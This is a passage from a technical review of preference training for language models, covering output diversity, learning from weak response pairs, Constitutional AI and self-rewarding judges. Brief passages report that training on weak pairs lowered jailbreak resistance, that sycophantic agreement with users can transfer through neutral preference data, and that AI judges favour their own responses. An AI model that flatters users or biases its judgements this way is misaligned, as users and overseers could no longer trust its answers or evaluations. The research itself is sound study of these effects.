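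The survey can't show how far this ability extends, because all the options people saw came from a model. A participant who wanted something that Llama doesn't write under any instruction would have had to pick the least bad option, and the results would not show that the preferred response was missing. In an earlier exploratory round, about 200 people per country could describe their own preferred responses, but the researchers used that round mainly to decide which value scales to study.

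Success on broad values also doesn't imply success on personal style. Asking for "diverse values" is reasonable when the missing feature is religion or economic security, but it would probably not produce a personal style like "some EYE SCREAM". Zhang and colleagues chose the two scales because standard data should at least capture these, and they accept that their positive result is weaker than their negative one. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results of such measurements depend on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them acceptable, and that automated judges need checking against people, especially on unfamiliar perspectives.

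The researchers then collected human preferences this way for the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% are not in English. For the first message of a conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged the same candidates for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where individuals disagree. The annotators needed to know some English, and the researchers could not balance the sample by education. They leave it to later work to determine whether models trained on the dataset serve individuals better.

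### How similar are the outputs of current models?

The 21 models in the survey are now old, and two value scales cover only a small part of what people might want. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured more generally how similar models' responses are. In the study, 25 models each wrote 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The responses were compared using embeddings, with unrelated texts scoring 0.1 to 0.2. Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth.

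However, two good answers to the same question will always have a lot in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that responses expressing different ideas about the same prompt have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Ordinary pairs score above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some real convergence, but much less than a comparison with unrelated texts suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody had collected human answers to the same prompts.

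*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings by asking for a single word. It gave 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 96 requests such as "Name a tree", repeating each request eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the tree answers, while only 31% of American students in an older study named it first. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 comparable categories. When asked for fruits, 14% of people named "orange" first, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. Newer releases tended to be more conformist in four of the six major model families, though some recent Claude models were less conformist than earlier ones.

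The results suggest that drawing candidates from several current models adds less variety than one would expect from the number of models. Even with one vote per model, the top answer received 75% of the votes on average, compared with 34% among people. However, one-word answers are very different from emails, and the students, unlike the models, were asked to list as many examples as they could.

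Yang, Wenger and So (2026) come closest to measuring coverage as theorists use the word, in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*. They collected human responses to three tasks: inventing uses for an object, listing unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They then measured what share of those responses had a model response close by in embedding space. Five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters covered 50 to 55% on average at temperature 1, while an equally large second sample of people covered about 89%. The models fell furthest behind on unusual human responses, and pooling their outputs added little.

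Temperature mattered much more here than in the values study. At a temperature of 0.3, coverage was only 21 to 40%. The results probably differ because the studies count different things. Random token choices can produce a new use for a rope, but they seldom change the values behind a whole answer.

Asking for variety has limits too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it is a poet who avoids clichés. Embeddings of the responses became much more spread out, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0 at best, an increase that could be due to chance. A general request for something different may just replace one standard answer with another. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and another 34% were rambutan. Models do have more range than this. *Language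 Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), a study of 1.1 million poems from 16 models, found a long tail of poetic ability beyond the stock words and rhymes.

Much of the narrowing in responses happens before anyone samples preference pairs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much responses to the same prompt differed at each stage of training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. In the version trained to reason before answering, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of two other models removed 62% of the original diversity, and DPO another 4%. On PRISM's prompts, which deal with values and controversial subjects, the finished model had lost 78%. In the version that answers directly, fine-tuning on data from more sources removed 38% and DPO a further 23%. Some of this loss is welcome, because giving fewer wrong answers also reduces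 variety.

Fine-tuning may mostly strengthen tendencies the base model already has. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that models without instruction training also reuse a small set of metaphors. In Parikh's tests of the larger Olmo 3.1, the base model ranked the most popular answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories, but gave it only 23% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave that answer 54% of the time.

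## When do comparisons between poor responses still teach a model?

Pairs of poor responses are often useful as training data, so preferences between off-target responses can matter. The best evidence comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, which they call the delta, even when neither response is better than what the model already writes.

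### Weak responses over weaker ones

Geng and colleagues started from the fine-tuned 8B model that Tülu 3's developers used for preference training. In the original recipe, strong models such as Qwen 2.5 72B respond to about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the responses at a cost of roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had one small model write every chosen response and the next smaller model in its family write every rejected one. They treated the larger model's response as better without having anyone judge the pairs.

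The table shows the average over 11 benchmarks and the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The last two columns give the scores of the model that wrote the chosen responses.

| DPO data for the 8B model | Average | GSM8K | Chosen model's average | Chosen model's GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 76.0 | – | – |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 45.8 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 75.7 |
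| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 57.5 | 77.7 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 84.2 | – | – |

The best inexpensive dataset beat the original by 0.4 points. However, Qwen 3B was slightly better on average than the model it helped train, and it solved twice as many problems on MATH, a harder math test. The 5.5-point gain on GSM8K from the Llama pairs is less surprising than it sounds, because Llama 3B was only 0.3 points behind on that test.

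Qwen 1.5B is the clearest case. It scored lower than the 8B model on nine of the 11 benchmarks, often by a wide margin, but training on Qwen 1.5B's responses still raised the 8B model's score on eight of those nine.

Training a model to imitate weak responses can make it worse, even when preference training on the same responses improves it. Geng and colleagues removed the stronger models' responses from UltraFeedback and trained Llama 3.1 8B on what was left. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. *Olmo 3* reports a similar result for a reasoning model, which got worse with further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's reasoning but benefited from the same reasoning when it was paired with poorer responses.

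### Does the difference do the work?

To check that the gains came from the difference between the paired responses, Geng and colleagues ran an experiment in which the reward was the number of bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B normally averages 5.9. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. But when they used DPO to train it to prefer three headings over two, it averaged 81.1 and turned almost every word into a heading. Training it to prefer two over three cut the average to 1.1.

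They also trained it on pairs in which both responses had three headings, and the average barely changed, from 5.9 to 6.1. A real model therefore showed the same cancellation as the playful-email example.

A more realistic check gave weaker results. Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.4 points when trained to prefer its own responses to those of its 3B sibling, and lost 0.7 when trained to prefer the sibling's. Both changes are in the predicted direction but small.

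A model can also learn unwanted differences between responses. After training on the Qwen 3B pairs, the 8B model's average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect this happened because Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the preferred responses came from the less safe model. That can't explain the whole drop, since training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered resistance, to 79.1.

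### How two bad teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each model is a list of $d$ weights, $\theta$, that sorts random points into two classes, and the weights $\theta^*$ sort them all correctly. A model's accuracy depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. A perfect model has $\alpha = 1$, and one that does no better than chance has $\alpha = 0$.

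A student with cosine $\alpha_0$ learns to prefer the labels of a teacher with cosine $\alpha_c$ to those of a weaker teacher with cosine $\alpha_r$. On average, each update moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The part of this movement that points towards $\theta^*$ is proportional to $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however bad both teachers are. The rest comes from their mistakes. The student improves at first if

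$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, N$$

where $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' mistakes lines up with the student's own. With many dimensions, unrelated mistakes are nearly perpendicular, so $N$ is usually small. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. If the teachers are equally good, the left side is zero and the useful signal disappears.

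The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. In that example, if all the mistakes are exactly perpendicular, stopping training at the best point raises the student from 80% to only about 80.2%. Training for too long eventually lowers it to about 57%. The gains in language models are far bigger, so something else must be helping. Models from the same family may share many of their mistakes, which would then cancel out and leave a cleaner signal, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

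### Does the chosen response matter more than the difference?

Pan, Cai and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025). They started from the same 8B model, collected five responses to each prompt, and ranked them with a reward model. The table shows their results on UltraFeedback prompts. AlpacaEval 2 tests general chat, scored by an automatic judge, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

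| Chosen over rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 | 46.8 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Medium over worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 58.0 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 61.3 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 62.2 |
| Best over low | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Best over medium | 34.2 | 80.2 | 59.4 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 79.0 | 58.7 |

Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval when the rejected response was always the worst one. Changing the rejected response moved the score by at most 2.9 points, and its effect on the other tests had no consistent direction. Because improving the chosen response also widens the gap between the two responses, they tested the two effects separately. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval when the gap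 stayed roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses stayed the same.

Training on low-over-worst pairs gained 13.1 points over no DPO, compared with 23.8 for the best pairs. Poor pairs look bad when Pan and colleagues compare them with other datasets, but in this table they are clearly better than no preference training, which is the comparison Geng and colleagues make. The tiers only rank responses against each other, so a "low" response may still be better than the 8B model's own. The results were less favorable on a smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant, where low-over-worst pairs added 2.5 points on AlpacaEval but lowered instruction-following by 7.8.

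The two papers also agree that a wider gap brings diminishing returns. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and found that performance rose with the gap until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point quality scale, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen responses also helped in their tests, but only until those responses were about as good as the starting model's. Pan and colleagues saw no such limit. The choice of tests may explain part of this difference. Pan and colleagues found large effects on AlpacaEval, but GSM8K scores changed by less than two points between the low and best chosen responses. Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 benchmarks, most of which have right answers.

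Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimizes the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the result is exactly $\pi_w$, the distribution of the chosen responses. This has been taken as a sign that DPO shouldn't produce responses much better than the chosen ones. But with the smaller values of $\beta$ that developers use, the same formula allows it. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for each source, with an average of 6 for the reference model, 3 for the chosen responses and 2 for the rejected ones. The formula then gives a new average of $6 + (3-2)/\beta$, or 16 when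 $\beta = 0.1$. For a given $\beta$, the gain over the reference model depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected averages, so with no gap the average stays at 6. In practice, the result depends on whether the network extrapolates the trend that far beyond its data.

One of their theorems appears to rule that out, because it holds that a DPO update leaves a response's probability unchanged if the data could never have included that response. However, the proof treats each response's score as a separate number that training can adjust on its own. In a neural network, one update changes many responses at once, and the model that wrote 81 headings was never shown more than three in that training run.

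### Extrapolating through shared features

Song and colleagues explain when a model can correctly judge responses outside its data. In their example, two features describe three responses. Response A has features (1, 0), B has (½, ½) and C has (0, 1). Let the first feature be worth 1 and the second 10, which makes the rewards 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints these two weights in the opposite order, which would make C the worst response.)

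The labels compare only A and B. The reward gap between them is half the difference between the two weights, so with enough labels we learn that the second feature's weight is 9 higher than the first's. C differs from B in the same way that B differs from A, so its reward must be 4.5 higher than B's. If the reference model produces all three equally often and $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy produces C 98.9% of the time and B only 1.1%. B becomes rarer even though it won most of its comparisons, which may be why DPO often lowers the probability of both chosen and rejected responses.

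Song and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 shared features. They labelled pairs from 50 of the responses, which varied in all 16 features but did not include the best response. DPO and reinforcement learning both made that unseen response more probable and the preferred responses in the data less probable. When responses don't share features, as in their simulation with 500 unrelated responses, DPO can make the wrong responses more probable.

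The same reasoning applies to the user who wants playful emails (weights of 2 for clarity and 4 for playfulness) when the model has learned only the clarity weight from pairs of plain emails. The last column shows how the ideal policy for this learned reward, with $\beta = 0.5$, changes each email's odds relative to the plain, clear one.

| Email | In the data | Clarity | Playfulness | True reward | Learned reward | Change in odds |
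|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, muddled | Yes | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | × 0.14 |
| Plain, clear | Yes | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | × 1 |
| Plain, very clear | No | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | × 2.2 |
| Playful | No | 0.6 | 1 | 5.2 | 1.2 | × 0.45 |

Comparisons between mediocre emails teach the model to write more clearly than any email in its data. They also make the user's favourite email rarer, because it's slightly less clear than the plain one. With the true reward, the favourite email's odds would have risen about 1,300-fold.

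### Later tests of weak pairs

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the idea to models that reason step by step. They trained an 8B model to prefer a 7B model's reasoning to a 3B model's, without checking any answers. The 8B model's mathematics scores improved about as much as they did with answer-checked reasoning from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning the 8B model on the 7B model's reasoning alone made it worse.

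Comparisons between weaker models' responses can also hurt a stronger model. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training on pairs from a 7B and a 3B search model lowered a stronger model's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of questions that need several facts. The study also checked how reliably model size identifies the better response. On reasoning tasks, when exactly one response matched the reference answer, it came from the larger model only about two-thirds of the time.

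*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. They took a preference dataset built for the 1B version of Olmo 2, with responses from many models and an automatic judge, and regenerated the responses to make new datasets, each using one larger and one smaller model. The original data raised the 1B model's average score by 4.8 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by a mean of 0.14 points. Geng and colleagues had found that weak pairs matched the standard data for the 7B version of Olmo 2, but they used different prompts and generators as well as a larger model, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

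Curci and colleagues blame the writing habits of the two generators. If the larger model uses some feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, then guessing the chosen response from that feature alone succeeds with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one model uses bullet points 90% of the time and the other 30%, the "better" response can be identified 80% of the time from bullet points alone. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't help. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only formatting distinguished one pair of models perfectly. Curci and colleagues also mixed responses from nine models, still without a judge. This worked better than using a single pair of models for three of the four models they trained, though the results remained well below those from the judged data. They didn't remove the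 formatting cues and retrain, so they haven't shown that the cues caused the failure.

### A hypothesis that fits both sets of results

General quality varies even among weak responses. A 3B model gets more sums right than a 1B model and follows instructions more closely, so a stronger model can learn from comparisons between their responses and become better than either at both. But if a personal style never appears in the candidate responses, comparing them can't teach the model that style. This would explain why weak pairs improve benchmark scores while 500 labels did so little in the ice cream test. It is a hypothesis, since none of these studies trained a model on weak pairs and then tested whether it suited a particular person.

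The two situations also differ in what the model could do before preference training. Tülu's 8B model already solved 76% of the GSM8K problems. Reaching 81.5% meant multiplying its odds of a correct answer by about 1.4, while making the one-in-100,000 playful email common would take a factor of nearly 100,000. The candidates came from weak models, but the model being trained already produced the wanted behaviour most of the time, which the model in the ice cream test probably did not.

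The heading experiment makes the boundary less clear. If one extra heading can lead to 81, a faint trace of warmth in one of two stiff emails might lead to a playful one. Researchers could help test whether ordinary samples contain such traces by simulating two users who have the same views on clarity, but one likes playfulness and the other dislikes it. Both users would label the same 500 pairs, all of which independent readers have judged to be free of humour, and the researchers would train a separate model on each user's labels. The hypothesis predicts that the two models will be equally unplayful. If the model trained on the labels of the user who likes playfulness reliably wrote funnier emails, the hypothesis would be wrong about what a model can learn from plain emails.

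*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that a model can pick up a tendency to agree with users through preference training on neutral data. So responses may carry traces of a trait that a reader would not notice, at least when different models write the two responses.

The other half of the hypothesis would be in doubt if weak pairs helped regardless of which response was preferred. Lee and colleagues found something close to this. When they trained the 8B model to prefer wrong answers to right ones, its mathematics score still rose by at least 0.8 points from about 71.1. They infer that the model learns more from the quality of the reasoning than from the answer. But a correct answer usually comes with better reasoning, so training the model to prefer wrong answers should also have taught it to prefer worse reasoning. Some of the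 gain may therefore come from preference training in general, and training on the same pairs with random labels would show how much.

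## Does the problem undermine Constitutional AI and other self-generated preferences?

Shaikh and colleagues extend their claim of irrelevance to Constitutional AI, in which models both write the candidates and label them under written principles. This goes too far, because Constitutional AI changes the model before drawing any pairs and usually aims to carry out a developer's principles, not to please one person. The objection is stronger when the aim is to suit an individual, but even then missing candidates are only part of the problem, because the procedure may contain no information about that individual.

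### How Constitutional AI makes its pairs

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why, and they wanted to train it without any human labels about harm. They started from a model that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful and nothing else. The procedure had seven steps:

1. The helpful model answered 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. People had written 42,496 of the prompts and a model had written the rest.
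2. The researchers drew one of 16 principles at random and had the model criticise its own answer under that principle, then rewrite it. They did this four times for each prompt, with a fresh draw each time.
3. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, along with the helpful model's ordinary answers to 135,296 requests for help.
4. The fine-tuned model wrote two new responses to each harmful prompt.
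5. Another model, usually one with only pretraining, read both responses and a randomly drawn principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. Its probabilities for the two options became the label.
6. The researchers trained a preference model (their name for a reward model) on these 182,831 comparisons and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
7. Reinforcement learning against the preference model then turned the fine-tuned model into the final assistant.

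One prompt asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The helpful model suggests going when the store is busy and taking small items. The first revision advises against theft and mentions food banks, and the next three revisions change little.

Crowdworkers compared the resulting models with models trained on human feedback by talking to two models at a time and choosing the better reply at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. After fine-tuning on the revisions alone, the model was more harmless than the helpful model but less harmless than a model trained on human labels for both qualities. After reinforcement learning, it was more harmless than both, with little loss of helpfulness.

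That is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that a model's labels are better than people's. The crowdworkers in the test were told to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier period, when workers chose the less harmful reply and so often rewarded evasion. The model trained on those labels had therefore learned a different standard from the one used in the test.

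### The objection and the reply

The objection is that the model in training generates both responses in each labelled pair, so judging them by a principle may only identify the less bad one.

Bai and colleagues already answered this objection in the original Constitutional AI paper. They explain that the critique-and-revision phase gets the model "on-distribution". Its main purpose is to change what the model writes so that reinforcement learning needs less exploration. The labelled pairs come from the model this phase produces, not from the unmodified starting model.

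In symbols, let $x$ be the prompt, $y_0$ the first answer, and $k$ a principle together with the critique it produced. The model writes its revision with all of these in its context, and fine-tuning teaches it to write the same kind of text when it sees only the prompt:

$$\pi_{\text{fine-tuned}}(y \mid x) \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{y_0,\,k}\big[\pi_{\text{helpful}}(y \mid x, y_0, k)\big]$$

After fine-tuning on the rewrites, responses that were rare given $x$ become common if they were common given $x$, $y_0$ and $k$. For example, suppose a model writes a playful email once in 100,000 tries by default but 30% of the time when asked to rewrite a draft playfully. Among 500 pairs from the unmodified model, the expected number with one playful and one plain email is 0.01. After ideal fine-tuning, it is 210.

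Fine-tuning the model before sampling pairs does not guarantee that a small number of labels will be enough. The ice cream test also tried pairs from a fine-tuned model, and 500 labels were still too few. But Constitutional AI used over 350 times as many comparisons, and a model can label that many without human annotators.

The reply leaves two things open. Revisions can contain only what the model writes when given the principles. In the grocery example, all four revisions recommend assistance programmes or food banks, so fine-tuning on them makes that one kind of answer more common. Bai and colleagues found that using more principles did not raise harmlessness scores. They believe it made revisions more diverse and so helped later exploration, but they did not measure the diversity.

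The other difficulty is that general principles need not include anyone's personal taste. A principle about being ethical and polite gives a model no reason to write "some EYE SCREAM", and might give it a reason not to. Bai and colleagues expected that the method could also change a model's style, tone or personality, but did not try it. Their helpfulness comparisons, the part of their data closest to everyday taste, still consisted of pooled human labels on model-written responses.

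### Whose reward is the target?

Whether a response counts as missing depends on what the preference data is for. The philosophical paper *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for listening to annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge, they may supply evidence about some fact (including what a community thinks), or they may have authority to decide because they represent the public.

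In Coyne's analysis, Constitutional AI combines these roles. The designers choose principles that extend their own preferences, while the labelling model draws on its pretraining for the meaning of words such as "harmful". In Collective Constitutional AI, a variant, a representative outside group chooses the principles, which gives those principles a claim to authority. None of this gives special standing to the model's user. If the reward is the developer's, and the developer wants polite emails, a model that never writes "friggin" is not missing anything.

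When the target is a developer's principles, the developer can also try to address missing candidates by putting the principles in the prompt and checking whether the responses improve. An individual user's taste is harder to put in a prompt because the user may never have described it.

*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's current document, describes the company's intentions for its general-access models. One intention is that the model should attend to what each user wants, including "background desiderata", which are standards that users hold without stating them. For example, someone who asks for help with code probably doesn't want it in a different programming language. A general document can tell a model to look for such preferences, but it can't list them for each user. A judge that applies the document during training faces the same limit.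 If the conversation contains no clue that a user likes jokes, the judge can't tell whether that user would prefer an email with a joke or one without.

### Missing candidates and mistaken judges

Self-generated preferences can therefore fail to reflect a user's true reward in two separate ways. The pairs may not include the responses the user wants (a *candidate gap*), and the labeler's reward may differ from the user's (a *judge gap*).

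Suppose the user has weights of 2 for clarity and 4 for playfulness, and a judge gives clarity the same weight but doesn't care about playfulness. The user would choose the playful email over the clear, plain one 97% of the time, but the judge would do so only 40% of the time. Adding playful emails to the pairs would close the candidate gap, but this judge's labels would then push the model slightly away from them. Collecting more of these labels wouldn't correct the error, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the judge's preferences.

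If every email in the pairs is plain, the user and the judge choose the same way. A developer who compared them on those pairs would find perfect agreement, so a candidate gap can hide a judge gap.

### RLAIF with an off-the-shelf judge

Bai and colleagues introduced the term *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) for training on labels from a model, but their system still mixed in human labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner comparison. They trained one reward model on people's labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 L, a general-purpose Google model, using the same pairs from public datasets of summaries and conversations. PaLM 2 L judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its probabilities to reduce its bias towards one position.

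They then trained a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS, against each reward model. The table shows the percentage of times human evaluators preferred the first model named.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels vs. starting model | 71 | 63 |
| Human labels vs. starting model | 73 | 64 |
| AI labels vs. human labels | 50 | 52 |
| AI labels from a judge of the policy's own size vs. starting model | 68 | – |
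| Direct AI scores, no reward model, vs. starting model | 74 | 66 |

Evaluators rated the harmlessness of each response separately. They considered 88% of responses harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels, and 64% before either kind of training.

Both arms used the same pairs, so these results concern only the judge gap. That gap was too small to detect when a pool of evaluators judged general quality. The experiment could not reveal a candidate gap, because anything missing from the pairs was missing for the human labellers too. It also did not test whether the AI labels matched any particular person's taste.

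The variant in the table's last row has the judge score each new response from 1 to 10 during training, which removes the fixed set of pairs and the reward model trained on it. Lee and colleagues designed this variant to address response shift. It does not fill a candidate gap, because the judge can reward a playful email only if the policy writes one.

In the helpful-dialogue version of that test, the judge was the same checkpoint as the starting policy. The model therefore improved by scoring its own responses, although only the judge had instructions on what to look for.

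### Models that write and judge their own responses

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model to write answers and grade them, and kept updating it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The model then wrote four candidates for each new prompt and graded each three times on a five-point rubric. The highest- and lowest-scoring candidates became a pair for DPO, and the improved model repeated the process. The two rounds of DPO used 3,964 and 6,942 pairs.

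With GPT-4 as an outside judge, the model after its first round of DPO beat the model before it in 55.5% of comparisons and lost in 11.7%, with the rest tied. The second round brought a similar gain, with 47.7% wins and 12.5% losses against the first-round model. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second.

Categories such as mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. Yuan and colleagues infer that the training mainly helped the model make better use of knowledge it already had. The model's grading also came to agree more with human rankings in the dataset that supplied the seed examples. This suggests that a judge gap can shrink during self-training, although here the grading moved towards the preferences of those particular annotators.

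Both gaps remain for a user with an unusual style, because the four candidates come from the model's ordinary sampling and the same rubric applies to every user. The rubric gives one of its five points to a response "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". That makes sense for answering questions, but it is nearly the opposite of what someone wants in an email written in their own voice. A response that included "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone" might lose that point.

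Problems of this kind don't average out, because collecting more labels reduces noise but not bias. Nathan Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a rule of thumb that human preference labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. The textbook also cites findings that models tend to prefer their own responses to those of other models, which would favour the default style whenever it competes with a user's demonstration.

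Human labels have a judge gap too. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often make up an answer on the spot because a task demands one. In its analysis of a dataset of harm ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. A user labelling their own emails is at least the right person to ask, but their choice may be almost random when they would never send either draft.

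### Pairs made with contrasting prompts

Some methods try to build the missing variation into each pair. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) observe in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* that two responses to the same prompt may differ too little to be useful. Following an earlier method, RLCD, they have the model write one response under a positive instruction $p_+$, such as to follow strict ethical guidelines, and the other under a negative instruction $p_-$, such as to ignore ethics altogether.

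In RLCD, the response written under the positive instruction counts as the better one. But sampling is random, so the supposedly worse response is sometimes better. Liu and colleagues therefore have the model check each pair, by comparing how probable each response is under the two instructions:

$$R(y_1, y_2) = \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid p_+, x)}{\pi(y_1 \mid p_-, x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid p_+, x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid p_-, x)}$$

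They find it hard to explain directly why this works and offer a hypothesis about individual tokens, but Bayes' rule gives a simple interpretation. Suppose someone who knows the model's probabilities considers the two instructions equally likely before seeing a response. Each logarithm is that person's log-odds, after seeing the response, that the instruction was $p_+$. For example, if the instructions are to be playful and to be formal, an email 20 times as probable under the playful instruction scores $\log 20$, or 3.0, and one equally probable under both scores 0. The judge's reward therefore depends on how the model's own probabilities differ between the two instructions.

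The full method, called DLMA, adds this score to the DPO loss as a margin by which the better response should win. The next table shows how GPT-4 judged a seven-billion-parameter version on a dataset of safety-related prompts.

| DLMA compared with | Wins (%) | Losses (%) | Ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLMA with both responses written under the same prompt | 53 | 24 | 23 |
| DLMA without the score | 30 | 17 | 53 |
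| RLAIF | 56 | 8 | 36 |
| The untrained model, given the positive instruction | 47 | 18 | 35 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | 45 | 34 | 21 |
| RLHF on human-labelled pairs | 40 | 38 | 22 |

The first two rows separate the gaps better than most experiments do. Changing how the model wrote the candidates made a clear difference, and improving the labels made a smaller one. The result against RLHF is nearly a tie, and both models are old and small by current standards.

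DLMA outperformed the untrained model given the positive instruction, so training did more than make that instruction permanent. Pan and colleagues' formula for the ideal DPO policy suggests why. When $\beta$ is small, training can exaggerate the contrast between the two instructions well beyond what the positive one produces by itself.

Contrasting prompts narrow the candidate gap only for the qualities they specify. A pair of responses written to be ethical and unethical will differ little in playfulness. Someone has to know that playfulness matters before asking for it, and even then the model may respond with a pun about scoops, whereas this user would write in capitals to be playful.

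### Does self-training add behaviour or concentrate it?

A model that trains on its own output has no outside source of facts. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose that such training can still help because models often recognise a good response more easily than they produce one. Training can therefore move probability onto responses the model already rates highly, which they call *sharpening*.

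Most of their theory uses a very simple self-reward, the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives the whole response. Putting it into the solution for the ideal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Raising every probability to a power above 1 makes common responses more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose we treat each kind of email as a single response, and a playful one has odds of 1 to 1,000. With $\beta = 1$, the odds are squared and fall to 1 to 1,000,000. With $\beta = 0.1$, they fall to 1 to $10^{33}$.

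Real emails come in many wordings, and sharpening acts on each wording separately. Suppose 90% of a model's emails are spread evenly over a million wordings, while the other 10% all use one stock text. Squaring the probabilities and renormalizing gives the stock text over 99.9% of the output. Sharpening therefore favors the most predictable wording, even if it belongs to a less common kind of email. It reduces the share of personal writing both because such writing is rare and because its wording varies.

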